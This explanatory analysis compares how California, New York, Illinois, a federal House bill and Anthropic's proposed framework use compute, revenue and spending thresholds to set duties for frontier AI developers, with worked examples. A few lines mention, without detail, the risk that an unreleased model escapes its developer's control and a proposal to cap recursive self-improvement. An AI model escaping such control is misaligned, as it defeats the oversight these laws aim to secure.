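All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems and retailers. These companies have duties under SB 53 only if they train a frontier model. One that did would have the full duties from its first training run, while a start-up with the same model would have the lighter ones. The critic thinks this discourages such companies from building their own models, but concedes that almost all would license one anyway because it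 is cheaper.

### A laboratory that grows quickly

The revenue test counts only revenue from the preceding calendar year. A laboratory with no affiliates that trains a large model in 2026, before it has much to sell, and succeeds in 2027 could not meet the test until 2028.

| Year | What the laboratory does | Revenue in the preceding year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $2 million | None | Frontier developer |
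| 2027 | Releases the model and earns $600 million | $2 million | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | Goes on selling the model | $600 million | Large frontier developer |

Throughout 2027 the laboratory has only the lighter duties. Its revenue that year equals what 2.5 million subscribers would pay at $20 a month, yet it does not have to publish a safety framework or a summary of any risk assessment. Its status changes on January 1, 2028, and the law gives it no further time to prepare.

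The framework the laboratory then writes must cover the model it already sells. But a developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. If the laboratory never releases a substantially modified version of the 2027 model, it never has to publish a summary for that model.

A developer can also leave the upper tier if its revenue falls. If this laboratory's revenue were only $450 million in 2028, it would return to the lighter duties in 2029. It would remain a frontier developer no matter how low its revenue fell, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

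Legislators could have shortened the delay by using revenue from the latest twelve months, or by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. Under the second method, the laboratory would pass the threshold in the first month it earned more than about $42 million. But a company could then move in and out of the upper tier during a year, and one good month might trigger duties that its annual sales did not justify. A completed calendar year gives a firm figure, but it causes a delay that matters most for the fastest-growing developers.

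### Who dropped out between $100 million and $500 million

It is hard to name a company that was exempted when the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the threshold was $100 million, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have exceeded both the compute and revenue thresholds. OpenAI's revenue was far above $500 million. xAI's own revenue was much smaller, but it had merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue probably kept it above the new threshold. Transformer expected the $500 million version to cover Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

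The higher revenue threshold therefore mattered mainly for companies that had not yet trained a frontier model. A developer takes a little over two years to grow from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue if its revenue doubles every year, and about a year and a half if it triples. The September amendment postponed the full duties by roughly that long for fast-growing developers, and a developer whose revenue levels off at $300 million a year may never have them.

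### The laboratory without sales

Some frontier laboratories may spend heavily long before they earn anything. Suppose one raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1 billion on training compute and sells nothing. At Heim and Koessler's price, it can train a model with about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, fourteen times California's compute threshold. SB 1047 would have covered it, since the run cost far more than $100 million. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties, because investment is not revenue.

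If the laboratory doesn't release the model, it doesn't even have to publish the basic facts. This fits poorly with the committee's argument for requiring summaries of risks from internal use, which was that the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release. Only large frontier developers have to send those summaries, and a laboratory that releases nothing is among the least likely to earn $500 million.

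*More on SB 53* criticizes the exemption because a model above 10^26 FLOP "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post also notes economists' worry that exemptions by size let large buyers pass regulated work to small suppliers. A corporation with $10 billion in revenue could pay an unaffiliated laboratory $200 million to train a frontier model for it. The laboratory would stay in the lower tier, and the corporation might not be a frontier developer at all, unless a court held that it had "initiated" the training and used the computing power itself.

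At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked about dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue. Wiener answered that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that the smaller developers would still have some duties. He also said that someone determined to go rogue would ignore any law. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that the whistleblower protections would help expose dangers. Those protections do apply at every frontier developer, and they do not depend on management's honesty.

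Wiener's answer works for a start-up that is short of money, but not for one with billions in the bank, which can pay for a safety framework as easily as a company with the same sum in sales. A better defence is that fewer people could misuse a model if its developer has no customers, and that investors will eventually want revenue, which brings the full duties. That defence covers only part of the risk, because a thief can steal an unreleased model, and the model can also escape its developer's control.

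Anthropic's spending figure would have solved most of this problem. If the upper tier had covered developers with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, the laboratory in this example would have qualified through its training costs alone, and a start-up with a $70 million training run would have kept its lighter duties. Spending is harder to check than sales because companies define research differently, but a well-funded laboratory already has to keep such accounts for its investors.

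### Whether the line penalises growth

A threshold can also discourage companies from crossing it. *More on SB 53* compares SB 53's threshold to a French rule that places extra obligations on companies once they reach fifty employees. It warns that such thresholds distort growth and can leave fewer companies to challenge the largest firms.

The danger that companies will limit their growth to stay under the threshold is probably small at $500 million. If the upper tier's duties cost a developer, for illustration, $5 million a year, a company growing from $490 million to $700 million would spend 2.4 percent of its additional revenue on compliance. It would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid that cost. The French comparison is also imperfect, because a firm with 49 employees reaches its threshold with one more hire and may gain little from that hire.

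The lower tier means fewer duties are new to a developer when its revenue reaches $500 million, since it already has a procedure for reporting incidents and publishes some information about each model. The calendar-year rule keeps a fast-growing developer under the lighter duties for longer, but it also gives the developer time to prepare. A company that passes $500 million in June has until January to write its framework.

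The critic grants that the exemption has a practical case, because compliance programmes are expensive and requiring one of every developer could protect incumbents from new competitors. But the critic advises companies not to count on the exemption for long. The legislature found that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

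## From cost to revenue: New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener added a revenue test to SB 53. The bill used a cost test, as SB 1047 had. But the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 uses California's thresholds instead, because Governor Kathy Hochul made her signature conditional on changes.

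### The cost test of 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that passed, defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million. Developers would calculate the cost from published US cloud prices at the start of training.

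The duties applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

The $100 million total mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A developer that had trained a frontier model from scratch already met it, because one such model cost more than $100 million.

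The first version of the bill, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in March, set no minimum cost for distilled models and used the $5 million figure as part of its test for large developers.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | No change | Above 10^26 FLOP |
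| Distilled model | Any model distilled from one of the above | Only if it cost more than $5 million | Only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
| Computing cost includes | Compute used in training | The final training run | Not applicable |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million on all of them | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on all of them | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates |
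| Who has lighter duties | Developers about to train a model that would make them large developers | Nobody | All other developers above 10^26 FLOP |

Law firms have mixed up the first two versions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the $5 million test for developers, an audit requirement and whistleblower rules to the law Hochul signed, but legislators had removed all three before the June vote.

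The changes between March and June exempted some models. If a laboratory spent $3 million distilling a small model from a $150 million flagship, it had duties for both models under the first print, but only for the flagship under the June text. The June text also counted only the cost of the final run, which helped developers near the threshold. If a developer spent $40 million on abandoned runs and $80 million on the final one, only the $80 million counted, whereas the first print arguably counted all $120 million.

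The first print would also have required a developer to publish a safety protocol, without the parts on testing, before training the model that would make it a large developer. The June text required a protocol only before deployment.

IBM and Meta objected that the bill would burden small developers, according to PYMNTS. Alex Bores, the sponsor in the Assembly, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. The bill's text supports his reply, even for companies that build their models by distillation.

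### Hochul's conditions

In New York, a governor who wants changes to a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments". The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. The changes can be technical corrections or, as with the RAISE Act, a near-complete rewrite.

Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with that of California's law, SB 53. She and Bores compromised on a version that took much of its wording from SB 53 and kept a few of New York's own rules, including the 72-hour deadline. She signed the original bill on December 19. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the signing followed pressure from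 the technology industry.

The statute and the agreement differed for three months. The December law was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, but Hochul didn't sign the amendments until March 27. The cost tests therefore seem to have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, repealed and replaced the entire original article. Its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer follow SB 53's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue.

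### Who changed status

The examples below use Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | June 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spends $1 billion on a training run and sells nothing | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Bank with $2 billion in revenue and one model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $84 million | None | Full duties |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and the same model | None | Lighter duties |
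| Start-up that distils one model from a rival's flagship for $20 million | None | None |
| Company that has distilled six such models for $120 million in all | Full duties | None |
| Laboratory with $2 billion in revenue that trains a $500 million flagship and distils a $20 million model from it | Full duties for both models | Full duties for the flagship only |

Laboratories without sales gained the most from the amendments. Under the June bill, "deploying" a model included using it, so even a laboratory that kept its model in-house needed a safety protocol and risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended law gives such a laboratory much the same lighter duties as SB 53 does, but without the whistleblower rules. As in California, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, whose maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million.

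But the switch from cost to revenue also brought in established companies with one relatively cheap frontier model. The old cost test exempted the bank in the table, for example, and the amendment removed that exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the switch as narrowing the group with the heaviest duties, which is true of laboratories with little income.

The June bill's exemption would also have grown as compute became cheaper. If the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite has held, $100 million will buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by January 2027, when the law takes effect. The bill would then have exempted any model trained from scratch with less compute than that, while the amended law covers every foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

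The switch from cost to revenue probably changed little for the best-known companies. A guide to SB 53 listed OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to exceed California's thresholds, and both very likely met New York's cost test as well. Judged by DeepSeek-V3 alone, DeepSeek would have stayed outside both versions. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its own R1 series, which was far below 10^26 FLOP. V3 was therefore not a distilled frontier model in New York's sense, even though its reported cost of $5.576 million was above the $5 million floor for such models.

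The amendments also changed two less-noticed exemptions. The June bill exempted accredited universities anywhere, to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended law exempts only those in New York State, plus Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. A private university in Massachusetts with $1 billion in revenue would face the law's full duties if it trained a frontier model and made it available in New York, though no university is known to be close to doing so.

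The June bill also passed the duties on to anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model. The amended definitions have no such rule. A company that buys a model but not the laboratory that made it has not trained anything, so it does not appear to be a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) places companies that only license or host other developers' models outside the law, and the buyer would be in the same position.

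### One rule for two states

Hochul wanted what she called "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to the National Law Review. Without a shared standard, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $140 million model would have had light duties in California and full duties in New York. It would have had to calculate its position from its accounts for California and from published cloud prices for New York, where the result could have depended on which chip it assumed. Different definitions would also have meant writing two sets of documents about the same model's risks. The trade association CCIA had listed such mismatches, including different definitions of catastrophic harm and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

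The amendments removed only some of these differences. The definitions now match, so the same test determines which companies are covered, but the companies' duties still differ. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and added a registration requirement and a fee for large frontier developers.

A uniform test also has a drawback, because two states that use the same definition leave out the same developers. New York's original bill would have imposed full duties on a laboratory with a $1 billion training run and no sales, which California leaves in its lighter tier. Any developer that wanted New York customers would have had to meet the stricter of the two standards. For anyone who sees California's lighter treatment of such a laboratory as a gap in SB 53, the difference between the states was an advantage.

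### What New York gave up on distillation

The same argument is stronger for distilled models, because New York's law was the only one of these state laws with a clause for them. Since the amendments, none of these laws covers a distilled model unless its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

But the clause covered fewer developers than it appeared to. A rival's $20 million copy of a frontier model counted as a "frontier model", but duties applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on frontier models in total. A company that distilled one model cheaply had no duties under the June bill and has none now. The clause also didn't cover copies of copies, because the source had to be a model trained from scratch.

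In practice, the clause mostly covered the smaller models that leading laboratories distil from their own flagships. Those laboratories have already assessed the flagships, so smaller models with similar abilities should pose few unexpected risks. But a laboratory might keep its flagship behind an interface, where it can monitor users, and publish the smaller model for anyone to download and modify. That release can create risks that the flagship's assessment did not cover, and the June bill required a safety protocol for the smaller model. The loss of this requirement matters most, although a large developer may choose to include such models in its framework anyway.

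The clause would also have been hard to apply to companies that distil from a competitor, because they would have needed to know whether the original model took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, which its developer may keep secret, and whether their own model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". A legislature that wanted to cover cheap copies would have to drop the $100 million total for distillers and find a way around the secrecy. It would then be regulating start-ups with $5 million models, which Bores had promised to leave alone. New York therefore gave up a rule that could have been a starting point for regulating distillation but would probably not have worked well as written.

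### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adopted the same thresholds with almost no argument over them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, the bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a separate frontier AI bill in February 2026, but in May she put new text into SB 315, which had cleared a committee in 2025.

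That first full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, already set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The thresholds in the Illinois bill never changed, but the wording around them did. On May 19 Edly-Allen added two sentences on modified models. Under the first, a company that trained a frontier model would not count as the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person made from it. Under the second, that person would count as a frontier developer if they met the definition for the modified version. Another amendment deleted both sentences two days later.

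The deletion mattered most to companies that publish open models, because it removed an explicit statement that they are not responsible for other people's versions. They can still argue that most duties concern only a developer's own models. A bank that adds 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP is also a little less certain of its position than in California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, covers a person who "trains" a frontier model using enough computing power, but lacks SB 53's reference to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". This wording probably leads to the same result but leaves more to interpretation.

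The bill's main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The May 11 text would have started the audits in 2027, but the final law starts both the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework in 2028.

A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), used a different threshold for the opposite purpose, to shield developers from liability. It covered any model above 10^26 FLOP or $100 million in computing cost. Developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The "or" favoured developers because it made this protection available to more of them. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments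 committee on May 22, the day after passing SB 315.

### Three matching laws

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an addition to a patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the laws cover nearly the same developers but impose different duties on them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the three laws' threshold definitions "materially identical" but lists different rules on audits, registration, incident-reporting deadlines and fines.

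For large frontier developers, the result is close to a national standard. A developer that sells nationwide has to satisfy all three states and is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each. Once it publishes its framework, people in the other 47 states can read it too. More states may follow, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

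Legally, however, there are still three standards. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state lets developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. SB 3444 would have gone further by also accepting compliance with another state's similar law. Without such a rule, a developer that complies with California's law must still report to New York and Illinois, and one state's regulator can find fault with a document that another accepted.

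Congress could displace all three laws, and any of the three states could end the match between them by amending its own. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed strengthening California's law. His proposal would set baseline safety standards, require third-party oversight, cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems) and give the state emergency power to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If adopted, it would give large developers considerably heavier duties in California than in New York or Illinois, even if California kept its thresholds.

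## The dispute in Congress over 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026, two members of the House of Representatives used the same figure in a federal bill. Anthropic wanted Congress to set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and add two financial tests to spare small companies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that 10^25 was far below the real frontier and that start-ups would bear the burden.

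### Two views of where the line belongs

Anthropic (2026) supports the 10^25 threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, where it warns that developers may come to need less compute to train a dangerous model. SB 1047's performance clause addressed the same problem. If, for example, the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a 10^25 threshold would give legislators about 3.3 years before developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model while staying below the threshold. The lower threshold also covers many more models, so Anthropic adds tests of revenue and research spending that only very large developers would meet. It might add a capability test later.

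On October 17, the day after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, Sacks asked on X whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold still marked the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the post.

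Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for those models would therefore also cover developers of much weaker ones, and rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms. Sacks also doubts the whole approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he said in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

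Both arguments imply that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but in opposite directions. The threshold should fall as methods improve if it is meant to track the compute needed to cause a catastrophe, but rise quickly if it is meant to track distance from the best models. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported for leading models, even a threshold of 10^27 FLOP would be a hundredth of the compute those models use in a little over three years. Sacks's objection therefore applies to any compute threshold that nobody updates.

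### From revenue to research spending in the House

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that members of both parties supported it, while the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

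The draft defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the terms California uses, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire a licensed private verifier and undergo checks twice a year, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, which cites FedScoop.

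On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), with different monetary thresholds. The bill has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
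| Large frontier developer | Is a frontier developer with more than $50 million in gross revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Is a frontier developer with more than $5 billion in gross revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

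Developers total their revenue and spending, including those of affiliates, over the preceding 36 months and recalculate them on the first day of every month. The large tier starts at an average of about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. California's revenue test is thirty times as high, at $500 million in a single year. The sponsors thus relied mostly on spending, rather than revenue, to keep start-ups out of the heavier tiers.

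Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defended the choice in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He said that tying coverage to substantial research investment kept the bill to a "handful of companies" and left start-ups alone. That is accurate for the two upper tiers, but a start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP enters the lowest tier whatever it earns or spends, and can be fined. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to every frontier developer, whereas California's civil penalties apply only to the large ones.

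Mid-sized developers benefited most from the change between June and July. For example, a developer with $800 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending would have had to hire a verifier under the June draft. Under the July bill, its 36-month totals are $2.4 billion and $6 billion, so it counts as large but not very large and needs only an auditor. An auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, while a verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

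The introduced text of the FRONTIER Act contains two drafting errors. It gives the compute figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives the intended 10^26. The more serious error is in the definition of an affiliate, which mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, so a corporation could keep its own revenue and spending out of the laboratory's totals. California's law covers both direct and indirect control.

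### What a spending test adds

The best argument for a spending test is that a company's spending on AI gives a fair idea of how many large models it can build, while its revenue may come from mortgages or groceries. The bank in the New York example, with $2 billion in revenue and a single model that cost $84 million to train, has full duties under the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier unless its total AI spending reached $1 billion.

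The 36-month window also covers a fast-growing developer sooner than California's calendar-year test. The laboratory in the earlier example earns $2 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. If it has already spent $1 billion on development and its 2027 sales come in evenly, its total revenue passes $50 million by the end of January, and it becomes a large frontier developer on February 1. Under California's law, it would not become one until January 2028. The federal bill allows 90 days to write the safety framework, although no developer would owe one until a year after enactment.

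But the large tier requires a developer to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, which leaves two gaps. First, a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, as it does in California, though one modest licensing deal would put it over the federal revenue threshold. Second, a developer with high revenue and low spending can avoid the large tier. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $250 million in annual AI spending spends only $750 million over 36 months, which is too little for the large tier, while California's law imposes full duties on it. If the federal bill displaced California's law, this developer would have fewer duties than before.

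Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. The bill counts amounts paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A company therefore cannot lower its total by spreading the expense of a purchase over several years. If a laboratory buys $900 million of training chips and writes them off over five years, its accounts show an expense of $180 million a year, but the bill appears to count the full $900 million.

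The bill is less clear about how to count equipment, such as chips, that companies use both to train models and to serve customers. If a laboratory pays $1.5 billion for a data centre and uses 60 percent of its capacity for training, the countable amount could be $900 million or $1.5 billion. The bill counts what is "attributable" to development, which suggests the lower figure, but the laboratory may not know its training share until long after it has paid. None of the rulemakings the bill orders deals with this question.

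Spending on security and safety testing also counts toward the $1 billion threshold, which seems a mistake. A laboratory that has spent $960 million on everything else would cross the threshold by spending $50 million on security and safety testing. This creates only a small incentive to skimp on them, but excluding them from the total would remove it with little downside.

### Anthropic's framework and the leaked draft

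When Anthropic suggested a spending test in July 2025, it did not say how the test should combine with a revenue test. The June 2026 framework specifies that a developer has duties if it develops models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary for general readers, says that the rules "should apply only" to models and companies that meet these conditions.

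The framework has a single tier. A developer that qualifies must publish a safety framework, report on its risks every six months, engage an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme. Other developers have no duties, however large their models. By contrast, California's law and the FRONTIER Act both impose some duties on every developer above their compute thresholds.

A lower compute threshold also affects the smaller models of companies that already qualify. If a laboratory distilled a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model from its flagship and released it for anyone to download, the FRONTIER Act would not treat the smaller model as a frontier model. Anthropic's proposal would require the laboratory to publish a safety report for the smaller model if it had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. New York dropped a distillation clause that would have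 covered the same situation.

The draft bill that Politico published on October 16 was based on this framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said it "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) includes his full statement.

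*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the September 29 version of the draft has a 10^25 FLOP compute test and a $500 million revenue test. If the draft follows the framework faithfully, a developer must meet both tests to be covered, and Sacks's ordinary start-up is exempt. If meeting either test were enough, Sacks would soon be right, because any start-up could come under the bill by training one model above 10^25 FLOP. But that would reverse the framework's central condition, and Anthropic has described no such change.

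Whether the draft kept the alternative threshold of $1 billion in research spending is less certain, because Rijo's one-line summary does not list it. Without that threshold, the draft would exempt a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold little. This narrower coverage would not help Sacks's argument either.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak, mostly for reasons unrelated to whom it covers. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. He prefers the FRONTIER Act, even though its compute threshold is ten times higher. Cimino said it was probably time to re-evaluate the "risk thresholds", but he meant the amount of harm that justifies blocking a model. The draft sets that at more than 50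 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Whether start-ups would be swept in

On compute alone, Sacks has a good case. At Heim and Koessler's price, a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and if their trend has held, it costs about $3 million by late 2026. Many companies can afford that. The European Commission's experts could not rule out that about 2,000 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in the year to August 2026.

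Under the June framework, a start-up below both the revenue and research-spending thresholds already has no duties, even if it trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the level Sacks associates with the frontier. Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 while keeping the other two would therefore newly exempt only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending whose largest model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Meta was presumably in that position in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B.

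Sacks wrote "eventually", so the better test is whether start-ups would cross the money lines later.

A start-up with $50 million in annual AI revenue passes $500 million in a little over three years if it doubles its sales every year, and in about two if it triples them. Successful start-ups would therefore come under the rules, but only once they earned half a billion dollars a year from AI, which most start-ups never do.

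The framework adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, so rising prices alone would not push a company over it. The footnote providing for this is attached only to the revenue figure. If the spending threshold stays at $1 billion, ten years of 3 percent inflation would reduce it to about $740 million in today's money, still far more than an ordinary start-up spends. Without an adjustment, a revenue threshold in the draft bill would lose value at the same rate, as California's does.

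Money raised from investors doesn't count until a company spends it on research. A start-up that raises $3 billion and spends $1.2 billion of it on research in a year would qualify even with no sales, and Anthropic's spending test is meant to cover that case. Sacks's worry about incumbents has some force here, because a well-funded challenger would face the full duties before it had any income. But a firm with that budget would not be small in the usual sense, and compliance would have to cost $12 million a year to take up even 1 percent of its research spending.

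Sacks's prediction is harder to answer if it is read as including established software companies. He wrote of "most of Silicon Valley", which includes many such companies, and the framework does not define "AI-derived" revenue. Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual sales, and customers use its AI features in 10 percent of them. It has $200 million in AI revenue. If that share rises to 30 percent, its AI revenue rises to $600 million, even if its total sales stay the same. If it has also trained one model above 10^25 FLOP, for perhaps $3 million, it would need an independent evaluator, a security programme and six-monthly reports for a model a hundred times smaller than the leaders'. This could happen to many companies as they build AI into everything they sell.

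The framework also doesn't specify whose compute counts when a company fine-tunes an open model. If the original developer's compute counts, the software company could cross the compute threshold just by adapting a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B for its customers.

A higher compute threshold, a narrower definition of AI revenue, and a rule counting only a company's own training compute would each affect whether the law covers these companies. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, but this helps only if the agency acts on its reviews.

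Sacks's complaint about small firms fits the FRONTIER Act better than it fits Anthropic's framework. The bill's lowest tier has no cost or revenue threshold, so only the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run keeps start-ups out of it. Such a run cost about $70 million in 2024 and, if the trend above continues, will cost $10 million around 2030. More and more start-ups would enter the lowest tier unless the Commerce Department used its power to raise the compute threshold. Their duties would be fairly light, but a fine of $1 million a day would be heavy for a company of twenty people.

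### One developer under each text

A hypothetical developer has trained its largest model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $50 million a year, all from AI, and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research.

| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No outside verifier | Revenue is below $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties | Compute is below 10^26 FLOP |
| Anthropic's June framework | All duties | Compute is above 10^25 FLOP and research spending is above $1 billion |
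| Leaked draft, if it keeps the spending test | All duties | Same as the framework |
| Leaked draft, if revenue is its only money test | No duties | Revenue is below $500 million |

The state laws would not apply to this developer either, since they start at 10^26 FLOP. In the EU its model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

If the developer's next model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the FRONTIER Act applies. The developer's spending is high enough for the large tier, which would require it to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. But that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. If the developer had no sales before this year, its revenue for that period is exactly $50 million, so it would not qualify.

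A start-up with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, $5 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending has the basic duties under the FRONTIER Act but none under Anthropic's framework, even though the framework has the lower compute threshold. The framework does cover the rich laboratory with the smaller model, which the Act does not. It is therefore hard to tell who has to comply from the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 without also knowing the revenue and spending tests and how they combine.

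### The bills in early December 2026

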